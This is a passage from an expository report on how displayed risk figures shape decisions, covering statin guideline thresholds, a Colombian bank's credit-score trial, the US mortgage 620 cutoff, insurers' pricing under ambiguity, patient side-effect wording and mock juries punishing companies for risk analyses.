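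The panel lowered its cut-offs to match. The last column of this table follows Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the American Heart Association's summary of the guideline:

| Category | Ten-year risk, old equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Consider a statin after discussion with the patient |
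| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-dose statin |

Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% changed little about how many people meet it, because someone whose risk was 5% under the old equations now typically has a risk of 2.5–3%. Among the 70 million adults aged 40 to 75 whose treatment depends on their calculated risk, 26 million met the old threshold and 25 million meet the new one.

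It became slightly harder to qualify for the firm recommendation to start a statin. A 7.5% risk on the old calculator corresponds to 3.75–4.5% under PREVENT, below the new cut-off of 5%. Under that recommendation alone, the 2026 guideline covers an estimated 3.0 million fewer US adults.

If the panel had adopted PREVENT and kept the 7.5% threshold, doctors would have stopped recommending statins to many people at higher risk. Only people with a risk of at least roughly 12.5–15% under the old equations would have qualified. Something similar happened more gradually with the 85% threshold for kidneys.

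The change of calculator suggests another explanation for the surgeons' unchanged advice. A surgeon who puts the risk of an operation at 65% may just mean that it is very dangerous. The calculator's 25% may show the surgeon that very dangerous operations have lower percentages than expected. The surgeon may then lower both the estimate and the percentage at which they would refuse to operate. Under the definitions used here, the surgeon's acceptance threshold has fallen, but the surgeon has not become more cautious, just as the US panel did not become more cautious by replacing 5% with 3%.

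### Adjustments that go one way

Under the 2026 guideline, when a person's calculated risk is borderline, doctors should also look for *risk enhancers*, such as a parent who had heart disease early or a chronic inflammatory illness. If the decision is still unclear for someone at borderline or intermediate risk, doctors can use a scan to measure calcium in the heart's arteries.

Risk enhancers can strengthen the case for a statin, but according to the guideline, their absence should not count as a sign of lower risk or a reason to delay treatment. This is hard to reconcile with a calculator whose estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 people all have a calculated risk of 4%, and 30 of them have an enhancer that puts their true risk at 6%. The other 70 must then have an average risk of about 3.1% for the group's average to be 4%. A doctor who raises the estimate for the 30 and leaves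 the other 70 at 4% will overestimate the group's overall risk and treat more people than the written threshold implies. The size of this effect is uncertain, because most enhancers have not yet been shown to improve PREVENT's predictions.

NICE's 2023 exception for understated risks also works in one direction.

### Thirty years instead of ten

The 2026 guideline expands treatment mainly by considering risk over a longer period. A statin is now reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their thirty-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL.

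The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a study of 10,383 people representative of the US adult population. Among adults who had no cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries and took no cholesterol-lowering drugs, 41% qualified for at least a discussion of statins under the 2026 guideline, compared with 26% under the 2018 one, an increase of nearly 25 million people. Among those aged 30–59, 8 million had a ten-year risk of 3% or more, and another 16 million had a lower ten-year risk but a thirty-year risk of at least 10%.

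The two figures differ partly because risk accumulates over time. If someone had the same chance of a heart attack or stroke in each decade, a thirty-year risk of 10% would mean a ten-year risk of about 3.5%, which is above the 3% line. The 16 million are mostly people whose risk is low now and will rise as they age. A calculator could correctly show the same 40-year-old a ten-year risk of 2% or a thirty-year risk of 12%.

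Unlike the switch to PREVENT, this change lowers the amount of risk that the guideline leaves untreated. The panel argues that damage to the arteries builds up over decades, so a person who waits until the ten-year figure is high will have missed much of the benefit. In an editorial on the study, the cardiologist Michelle O'Donoghue describes the main innovation more as widening the group of people with whom doctors should discuss long-term prevention than as lowering the treatment threshold.

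## Lenders and insurance underwriters

Banks and insurers earn money by accepting risks. Deciding whether to take on a risk, and at what price, is called *underwriting*. A transplant team can only accept or decline a kidney, but a lender can offer a smaller loan and an insurer can charge a higher premium. A displayed harm estimate can therefore change a deal's terms without stopping the deal.

### A credit score at a Colombian bank

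BancaMia lends to very small businesses in Colombia, most of which have no audited accounts. Its loan officers visit applicants and work out the figures themselves. For a restaurant, an officer might count the tables served at lunch and multiply by the average price of a meal. The officer then takes the application to a committee that also includes the branch manager and one or two credit specialists.

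The committee can approve the loan, change its size or length, or reject it. If the members can't decide, they refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer to collect more information. Both options are expensive for the bank, since a regional manager's basic pay is four to eight times a loan officer's. The committee members bear much less of the cost, because they earn the same bonus on a loan whoever approves it.

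*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested a new credit score in eight branches of a bank over four months. The score estimated the probability that a borrower would default, defined as falling more than 30 days behind on payments. It came without a recommendation and used only information already in the application file.

A research assistant sat with each committee and assigned applications at random just as the discussion began. Some committees' applications had no score, some had one from the start, and for the rest the committee made a provisional decision first, knowing that it would then see the score and could change its mind. J-PAL's *The Impact of Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia*, a summary of the trial, counts 1,422 applications:

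| Outcome | No score | Score at the start | Score after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 524 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Decisions that were rejections | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Average time per application | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Issued loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjusting for differences between the applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that the score made committees 4.6 percentage points more likely to reach a decision. Without it, committees failed to decide 11% of the time, so the score removed about two fifths of these failures. Referrals to a manager fell 2.3 points from 4.8%, and requests for more information fell 1.7 points from 6.3%.

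Committees also spent about 16% longer per application when they had an estimate. Most of the extra time went to the hardest cases, such as requests for large loans. Committees had tended to pass these cases on to someone else.

The score did not change the share of applications that ended in a loan. Committees rejected more applications, but only a few (about one, seven and eight in the three groups), and managers would probably have turned down these extra applicants anyway. Unlike the online participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment, the committees showed no clear sign of becoming stricter.

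BancaMia's committees behaved as if the score had narrowed the middle range in which Pauker and Kassirer's doctor would order a test before deciding.

### Did the loans get better?

The differences in default rates between the three groups could easily be due to chance, so Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar branches that had no scores. Loans from the trial branches were 1.2 percentage points less likely to default, and the amount collected per dollar lent rose by 1.5 cents. The evidence for the fall in defaults is fairly weak, as it is significant only at the 10% level.

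The trial branches made about as many loans as before, to borrowers with similar scores, so the fall in defaults, if real, didn't come from refusing people with bad scores. Committees may have used the extra discussion to fit the size of each loan to the borrower, much as child protection teams in Colorado seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores.

### The effect of expecting a score

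Committees in the third group had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, with the same information as committees that would never see one. They were still 3.9 points more likely to decide than the group without scores, and the difference grew to 5.2 points after the score appeared. About three quarters of the effect (3.9/5.2) therefore came before anyone had seen the score, although both figures are uncertain. Committees almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards.

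Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mainly gave committee members an incentive to use what they already knew. If it had helped only by providing information, committees should have waited for it. The bank did not tie anyone's pay to the score, so the researchers suspect reputation was involved, but their data don't show exactly how.

One possible explanation is that the score protects members from blame. A member may hesitate to back a borrower based on a personal impression, because a default would look like bad judgment. If a score is about to summarize the same facts, the member can expect some support for a sensible decision. The score could also expose members who exaggerate a friend's or relative's prospects, or who avoid taking a position on a case that turns out to be easy.

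Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The third group's first decision wasn't binding, and people commit more easily to an answer they can change a minute later. Once members have said "approve", they may stick to it. To test this, the bank could ask some committees for a provisional decision and then let them reconsider without seeing a score. But this explanation can't account for the whole effect, because committees that saw the score from the start also reached more decisions.

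In the first month, committees decided a larger share of applications with scores than without, by about 8 points. The difference had disappeared by the third month, as committees began to decide more of the cases without scores. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to work out the score from the file. That would explain the change if scores had helped by giving members information, but it fits less well with the idea that members worked harder because they were about to see a score. Perhaps members had got into the habit of deciding cases.

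### The 620 line in US mortgages

In the United States, lenders judge mortgage applicants partly by their *FICO score*, which ranks people by how likely they are to miss payments or have other credit trouble within two years. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. Risk changes gradually along the scale, but lenders have treated people with scores of 619 and 620 quite differently.

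Many lenders sell the mortgages they make to companies that bundle the loans and sell investors shares in the payments, a process called *securitization*. The buyers include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the US government set up to support the mortgage market.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used the 620 line to study whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. They found that subprime mortgages, which mostly go to riskier borrowers, defaulted about 10–25% more often just above the line than just below it, even though the borrowers above it had slightly better scores.

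They attribute this to investors' preference for loans with scores of 620 or more. An investor can see the score and the terms of the loan but not what a loan officer learned about the applicant's job prospects. A lender who expects to sell a loan has much less reason to find out such things than one who expects to keep it, since someone else will bear the loss.

In the 2008 draft of this study, Keys and colleagues report that more than twice as many low-documentation loans were securitized just above a score of 620 as just below it. Low-documentation borrowers give little or no proof of income, so a lender's own inquiries matter more. Among borrowers with full paperwork, Keys and colleagues found a similar jump in the number of loans at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults. They take this as a sign that a careless lender had less to overlook.

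### A rule about how hard to look

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, trace the credit score cutoff of 620 to instructions for lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give applicants with scores above 660 a "basic" review and those between 620 and 660 a "comprehensive" one. Below 620, lenders were to be "cautious" and examine every part of the applicant's credit history in particular detail. Fannie Mae set similar rules. Neither company refused to buy loans below 620, but lenders who sold to them were contractually required to follow the guidelines.

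Both companies then spread the rule through software that recommended either approving a loan or referring it to a person for closer inspection. The software's risk estimates changed gradually with the credit score, but it had special rules for scores below 620, so an applicant with 619 was much more likely to get a full manual review than a similar applicant with 620.

Bubb and Kaufman use a small model to show why a sensible lender might have such a line. The following version uses invented numbers. Suppose a detailed review costs $500 and catches half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs the lender $20,000. The review is worth its cost when

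risk of default × 0.5 × $20,000 > $500

which means when the risk is above 5%. Now take 1,000 applicants with a risk of 5.1%. The lender reviews them all and catches about half of the 51 who would default. It makes about 975 loans, and 2.6% of them go bad. Another 1,000 applicants have a risk of 4.9%, so the lender approves them without a review and 4.9% default. The applicants who looked slightly safer default almost twice as often, and the lender also makes more loans to them.

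Both explanations therefore predict more loans and more defaults just above 620, but they differ on the share of loans that lenders sell. Keys and colleagues need this share to jump at 620, because in their account the chance of a sale makes lenders careless. Under Bubb and Kaufman's explanation, the share may or may not change.

Bubb and Kaufman tested this with records that included both the loans lenders sold and those they kept. The last column of this table covers loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy:

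| Just above 620 | Keys and colleagues expect | Bubb and Kaufman expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Jump up | Jump up | Jump up |
| Default rate | Jump up | Jump up | Up 3.3 points from 23.2% |
| Share of loans sold | Jump up | Uncertain | Down 0.6 points |

The main dataset that Keys and colleagues used contained only loans that lenders had sold, which can hide this difference. If a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and 200 at 620, and sells 90% of both, the number of sold loans doubles from 90 to 180. But a loan at 620 is no more likely to be sold than one at 619, so the lender is no more tempted to be careless with it.

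Very large mortgages, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy, showed nearly the same pattern. There were 1,530 of these loans at a score of 619 and 3,238 at 620, and the default rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. The share sold rose by only 2 points, from about 81%. At 660, where the guidelines set another cutoff, defaults also jumped without a significant change in the share sold.

### The dispute over the evidence

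Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private companies would buy. They argued that only the private buyers cared about 620. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) responded in a companion paper, which found that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

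Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, argue that the effect is real for low-documentation subprime loans and works through both the share of loans sold and how long they take to sell. Bubb and Kaufman object to studying these loans separately, because the amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of how carefully it checks borrowers, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at 620. They also found that defaults rose at 620 among both low- and full-documentation loans, while the share sold fell slightly.

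Keys and colleagues also point to laws that Georgia and New Jersey introduced in the early 2000s and later weakened. They argue that the laws temporarily made subprime loans hard to sell. The difference in defaults around a credit score of 620 quickly returned once the laws were weakened. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, for example by restricting harmful kinds of loans, and that the share of loans sold did not change while the laws were in force.

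Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cut-off. It appears even where the chance of a loan being sold hardly changes, and it was still there in 2008–2009, after private securitization had shut down. Lenders may still have been less careful with loans they meant to sell. In the published version, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) conclude only that the cut-off can't be used to measure that carelessness.

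On their account, the label effect at the 620 line arose because the label changed how much lenders found out before deciding, and it need not involve anyone's acceptance threshold. The 85% line for kidneys also seems to affect decisions largely through the procedure attached to it. A programmer who inspects only commands with a stated risk of 5% or more could likewise have more accidents with commands rated 4.9% than with those rated 5.1%.

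### What insurers charge for uncertainty

A lender can learn from thousands of past borrowers, but insurers sometimes have to price events that are rare or have never happened. Experts may then give them a range instead of a single probability, or may disagree with each other. Economists call this uncertainty about a probability *ambiguity*.

Researchers have mostly studied how insurers respond to numerical risk estimates by asking insurance professionals to price imaginary contracts. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, to act as consultants to a computer manufacturer. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) extended the work to underwriters and to reinsurers, who insure other insurers, in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*. In both studies, people charged more when the probability of a loss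 was ambiguous than when it was precise.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, separated two kinds of ambiguity. They asked 80 people working for US insurers, most of them actuaries, to imagine covering 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane. Severe damage to a home would lead to a claim of $100,000. Two firms that the insurer often used had estimated the yearly probability of such damage, and their estimates took one of three forms:

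- Both firms said 1%.
- Both firms said somewhere between 0.5% and 2%.
- One firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

Participants gave the lowest yearly premium they would accept, leaving out administrative costs. The averages here are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average:

| Estimates | All hazards, average | All hazards, median | Fire, average | Flood, average | Hurricane, average |
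|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 | $1,137 | $1,342 | $1,369 |
| Both 0.5–2% | $1,596 | $1,500 | $1,614 | $1,620 | $1,549 |
| One 0.5%, one 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 | $1,479 | $1,758 | $1,765 |

Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike ambiguity. A homeowner would pay about 25% more if experts gave a range and 30% more if they disagreed.

### How much of the gap is simple averaging?

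The three sets of estimates can imply different expected losses. At 1%, the expected claim per home is $1,000. Someone who weights 0.5% and 2% equally gets an average of 1.25% and an expected claim of $1,250.

With the precise estimate, insurers charged 1.281 times the expected claim. The same markup on $1,250 gives a premium of $1,601, almost exactly what they charged for a range. On these averages, insurers who did not dislike ambiguity could have produced the whole 25% gap.

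Cabantous and colleagues considered this and recalculated insurers' markup, the amount they charged above the expected claim. They still found a higher markup under ambiguity, but they set the expected claim at $1,125 instead of $1,250, which overstates the markup. With the correct figure and ordinary averages, the markups are very close. Insurers charged 63% more than the expected claim when the estimate was precise, 69% more when it was a range and 66% more when the experts disagreed.

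The median insurer charged the expected claim when given a precise estimate, 20% more when given a range and 54% more when there was a disagreement. The averages depend heavily on people who charged a lot in every case, but the typical participant does seem to have charged for ambiguity. The survey supports some aversion to ambiguity, but less clearly than a reader might infer from the 25% and 30% figures.

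It also found that, for fires, disagreement led to premiums about 8% lower than a range did. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement led to slightly higher premiums than a range, but those differences could be due to chance.

Participants also expected different kinds of estimates for different hazards. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, and only 15% of participants found it unusual for two firms to agree on 1% for one. For a hurricane, 52% found the same agreement unusual, while 32% said this about a range. People who know how hard a risk is to calculate can find an exact figure suspicious.

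These were short online questionnaires about imaginary policies, and no participant's company stood to lose money.

### How a single figure can make a risk insurable

Suppose a homeowner will pay at most $1,500 for cover. An insurer can sell the policy if it would accept $1,281, but not if it needs $1,596. If the two expert firms replace their range with "1%", the house becomes insurable, although its risk of fire hasn't changed.

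Insurers have a good reason to care about uncertainty besides any personal dislike of it. *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity* describes the standard theory, in which an insurer tries to maximize profit while keeping its risk of ruin acceptably low. In the 1993 surveys, Kunreuther and colleagues found that concern about insolvency seemed to influence the premiums people set.

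The 1,000 homes show how this works. Assume that fires strike them independently and that the insurer wants to be 99% sure of paying every claim:

1. If the risk is known to be 1%, the insurer expects 10 claims. It needs enough money for 18 claims, or $1.8 million, to allow for bad luck.
2. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, the insurer expects 12.5 claims on average. But it may well be facing 20, plus bad luck, so it needs enough for 30 claims, or $3 million.
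3. Premiums equal to the expected claims bring in $1 million in the first case and $1.25 million in the second. The insurer must find the other $0.8 million or $1.75 million from its own funds.

The expected number of claims rises by a quarter, but the money the insurer must set aside more than doubles. Random variation in claims tends to average out over many homes, while an error in the estimated probability affects all of them at once. An insurer with $1 million available can cover the homes in the first case but not in the second.

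A precise figure can raise the acceptance threshold by lowering the cost of being wrong. That is useful if the experts have learned that the risk is 1%. If they have only left out their doubts, the insurer will set aside $1.8 million when it should set aside $3 million. If the true risk is 2%, the insurer will then run short about 62% of the time.

The same reasoning applies less to a single decision. A programmer who approves one command can average the possible risks. A company that lets an AI system run thousands of commands is more like the insurer, because an error in the system's estimates could affect every command.

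### Changes over time

These studies offer little evidence about normalization among lenders or insurers. The BancaMia trial lasted four months, although J-PAL reports that the bank kept using the new process. Cabantous and colleagues surveyed each participant only once.

The 620 cutoff lasted much longer than most of the effects in courts. Freddie Mac introduced it in 1995, and Bubb and Kaufman still found it in loans from 2009. Virginia's judges could ignore a recommendation without giving a reason, whereas mortgage lenders were bound by contracts and used software that applied the rule for them.

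As with kidney percentiles, the meaning of a credit score can change even when the rule stays the same. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of their loans. Interest rates increasingly depended on information that investors could see, such as the credit score. A statistical model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults in the later ones, especially among borrowers with low scores or little paperwork.

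The early model was trained on data about borrowers whom lenders had also checked in ways the data did not record. Once lenders relied less on those checks, borrowers with the same score and paperwork were riskier.

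## Drug side effects in numbers, and jurors who see a company's risk estimate

Unlike judges, surgeons and underwriters, most patients and jurors aren't trained to deal with risk. Giving patients numbers for a drug's side effects tends to make them more willing to take it. But in experiments where mock jurors decided how to punish a company whose product had killed someone, they imposed larger penalties if the company had calculated the product's risk.

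### What "common" means to a patient

In 1998 the European Commission issued guidelines that gave drug makers standard words for the frequency of side effects:

| Word | Official meaning |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 people |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

On this scale, a 7% chance of harm is "common".

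Berry, Knapp and Raynor, researchers in Britain, ran many of the early tests of how people interpret words like "common" and "rare" for side effects. Participants read a short leaflet that described a side effect in either words or numbers, then estimated how likely it was. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes one experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Officially, "rare" means at most 0.1%, so patients who read the word overestimated the risk by a factor of at least 180 on average.

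Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomized trials. The second column of this table shows how much higher people's estimates were with words than with numbers. The third shows how much more willing people were to take the drug with numbers, on a six-point scale:

| Side effect | Extra perceived risk with words | Extra willingness with numbers |
|---|---|---|
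| Very common | 32 points | 1.45 |
| Common | 35 points | 0.90 |
| Uncommon | 11 points | Not measured |
| Rare | 10 points | 0.39 |

People who read a number also overestimated the risk, though by less. In the trials that reported how many answered correctly, 9% to 50% of them gave the right probability, even though they had just read it. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some struggled with numbers and others thought their own risk was above average.

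European leaflets now give both the word and the number, but people still seem to overestimate the risk of common side effects. Webster and colleagues (2017), in *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, surveyed 1,003 people in England about the combined wording. For "common" side effects, 45% thought they were likely or very likely to get one, although at most one patient in ten does. For "uncommon" side effects, only 8.1% thought so.

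People also use the words inconsistently. In *Risk communication in clinical trials* (2010), participants chose the best word for a given frequency, and 45% called a risk of 1 in 200 "common". This conflicts with the view that "common" means about a third of patients, but the two results come from different groups of people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Perhaps people use the word to express how worrying a risk seems, and have to guess when a researcher asks them for a percentage.

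### Accepting more without tolerating more

Suppose a patient would take a statin if the chance of muscle pain were below 20%. If the leaflet describes the pain as "common", the patient may think the risk is 34% and refuse, but if it gives the number, they may think the risk is 8% and accept. The patient's threshold is 20% in both cases, and the number has only corrected an exaggerated belief.

The trials fit this explanation, because numbers lowered people's risk estimates and made them more willing to take the drug. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews a larger online experiment in which Peters and colleagues (2014) described a cholesterol drug to 905 adults. Those who read only words were more likely to overestimate the risks and less willing to take the drug.

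None of this rules out a change in the threshold as well. People were more satisfied with leaflets that gave numbers, and they may have accepted more risk from a drug whose maker seemed open about the risk.

Green and Chen's loan participants did not approve more applicants when they perceived less risk, perhaps because each of them judged 30 applicants and could keep rejecting the riskiest few. Most people in the side-effect trials judged only one drug, so they could not keep a steady rejection rate across many decisions.

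Most of the trials asked volunteers about imaginary prescriptions, and all of them measured the response immediately. Büchter and colleagues cite another review, which found that telling patients about benefits and harms had no significant overall effect on whether they started or continued a medicine.

A badly chosen number can also frighten people. In 1995, British doctors and the public learned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The risk had risen from roughly 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, an absolute increase of about 0.014 percentage points.

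### Percentages and frequencies

Many people find small probabilities hard to work with. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who design aids for patients, cites a US survey in which a quarter of people could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. About 75% could not turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. People with low *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers, tend to overestimate risks. Their mood and any labels next to the number also influence them more than they influence other people.

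Some researchers recommend frequencies such as "8 in 100 people" over percentages, but the evidence is thin. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, two online experiments with 148 and 137 people suggested that frequencies help some readers make more accurate estimates. In a third, with 187 people, frequencies did better than words for only two of four side effects. A trial with 134 people compared exact frequencies with ranges for four side effects of the cancer drug tamoxifen, and the exact frequencies did better for two.

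### When the number describes an increase

People may react differently to a numerical risk estimate when it shows that a familiar product has become more dangerous. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a study in which hundreds of US consumers considered new versions of household chemicals. They would pay an extra $1.04 a bottle for an insecticide that cut the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When asked what discount they would need to accept an increase of 5 in 10,000, almost everyone refused to buy the riskier version at all.

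The researchers then reduced the increase to 1 in 10,000. Even so, 77% refused, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. We can convert these answers into a price per poisoning:

- To avoid one: $1.04 / 0.0005 = $2,080
- To accept one more: $2.86 / 0.0001 = $28,600

The second price is about 14 times the first, and it leaves out everyone who refused.

One explanation is that losing safety feels worse than gaining it feels good, which would make people less willing to accept a product that gets riskier. Another is that people suspected the new formula had other, undisclosed dangers, and so perceived a higher risk than the researchers had stated. Viscusi discusses both, but the study doesn't separate them.

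### Ford's calculation

In 1972 a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was seriously injured. At the trial, lawyers used a Ford study that weighed the cost of safer fuel systems against the deaths and injuries they would prevent. Ford valued each death at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded to bereaved families. On that basis, the change would have cost $137.5 million and brought $49.6 million in benefits. The study concerned fires in cars that roll over, a different kind of accident from Grimshaw's, but it made Ford look callous. The jury awarded $125 million in *punitive damages*, payments on top of compensation that are meant to punish and deter. The award later fell to $3.5 million.

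In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. An engineer's memo from 1973 had estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

Viscusi, an economist, thinks that companies should make such calculations but that these two used far too low a value for a life. Economists prefer the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from the money people trade for small changes in risk. If 100,000 drivers would each pay $30 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $3 million to prevent one death. At the $7 million economists used around the time of the Malibu trial, moving the tank was worth about $77 per car, far more than it cost.

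### The mock-jury experiments

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether a better calculation would protect a company. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a written case about a fatal car defect. In the main versions, a change to the electrical system would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company hadn't made the change before the accident but had since fixed the design, and courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions, then said whether they favored punitive damages and, if so, how much.

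Some read that the company had done no risk analysis. Others read that it had valued each life at $800,000, or at the $3 million that the US road safety agency used at the time. By either figure, the change was not worth its cost, since ten lives came to $8 million or $30 million. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, added the last two versions in this table with 206 more people:

| What the company did | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
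|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000 | No change | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million | No reduction | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained how such analyses had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's own method received the largest penalty.

### Anger, anchoring and foreknowledge

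Viscusi's two main explanations are that jurors resent a company for putting a price on life and that they then anchor their award on that price.

Anger seems more important in the step from $1 million to $3.5 million. Every participant had already read the $800,000 figure, because it was also the compensation, so the company's analysis gave them no new number to anchor on. But angrier jurors should also have been more likely to want punitive damages, and they weren't. That may be because 85% were already in favor, which left little room for an increase.

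Anchoring better explains the increase in the award from $3.5 million to $10 million. If jurors had only been angry that the company valued life too low, a higher value should have reduced the award. Viscusi suggests that jurors felt they had to exceed $3 million to give the company a stronger incentive than it already had. That reasoning is more deliberate than the anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment.

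A third possible explanation is that participants were punishing foreknowledge. The company that did no analysis "did not believe" the risk "would be significant", while the companies that did one had put a value on the lives they expected to lose. After an earlier trial over a fire in a GM truck, jurors kept telling an interviewer, "they knew". An experiment could separate the effect of foreknowledge from that of putting a dollar value on lives by including a company that predicted ten deaths but never priced them.

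In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun (2000) questions another explanation, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight alone can't explain why the groups differed. MacCoun also notes that there is no evidence that participants who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. On this view, some of the results may reflect a real disagreement between economists and the public about what makes a company blameworthy.

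### Taboo trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a *taboo trade-off* as an exchange between money and something a community treats as sacred, such as a life. A *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred things, such as one child's life and another's. Their theory predicts that people will condemn someone for even considering a taboo trade-off, and more so the longer that person thinks about it.

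They tested this by telling 228 people about a hospital director named Robert. In the taboo version, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, there was one liver for two dying boys. Participants rated their outrage from 1 to 7:

| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
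|---|---|---|
| Money over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Robert looked better if he thought for a long time when choosing between two boys, but worse if he did so when choosing between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy. A corporate risk analysis is a written record of long thought about a taboo trade-off, so it might anger a jury for the same reason.

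The theory may also explain why awards fell back to $1 million in the last version of Viscusi's experiment. Participants read that the company had instead made other design changes that might save more lives for less money, so its decision looked closer to a choice between lives than a choice between money and lives.

Taboos vary between people and situations. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, buying and selling things like votes and body organs outraged most political activists but hardly bothered libertarians. Later findings differ on how firm such values are. *What's bad is easy* concludes that taboo responses come mainly from emotion, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* describes research challenging the idea that people with sacred values refuse to consider consequences.

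### How far real juries behave this way

Viscusi's participants read a short summary and answered a survey. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes the wider program of mock-jury research that Viscusi contributed to and the oil company Exxon largely funded. In one of the program's experiments, only two of the 13 sentences describing the case gave the defendant's side. In another, participants heard how much the plaintiff wanted but no lower figure from the defense. Other studies have found that a defense figure weakens the influence of the plaintiff's figure.

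Large punitive awards are also unusual. Vidmar reports that Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998, and about 7% of them, fewer than two a year, involved defective products.

The dollar amounts in the experiments are a poor guide to what a real jury would award. The direction of the effect is more believable, since jurors in the GM cases gave similar reasons for their anger. But the Ford and GM cases became famous because the companies lost so badly, and we don't know how often a risk analysis has helped a company or made no difference.

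### Before and after the harm

Several differences between patients and jurors could explain their opposite reactions. Patients would suffer the harm themselves but also get the drug's benefit, while jurors see a harm to someone else and a company that calculated the risk and kept the savings. A low probability reassures a patient about a future harm, but it means little to a juror when the death has already occurred.

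Who is being judged may matter too. In MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, people on jury duty treated a corporation more harshly than an equally wealthy individual.

No experiment here changed just one of these factors. A useful experiment would show people the same estimate, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and vary whether they read it before or after the accident and whether the victim or the company made the choice.

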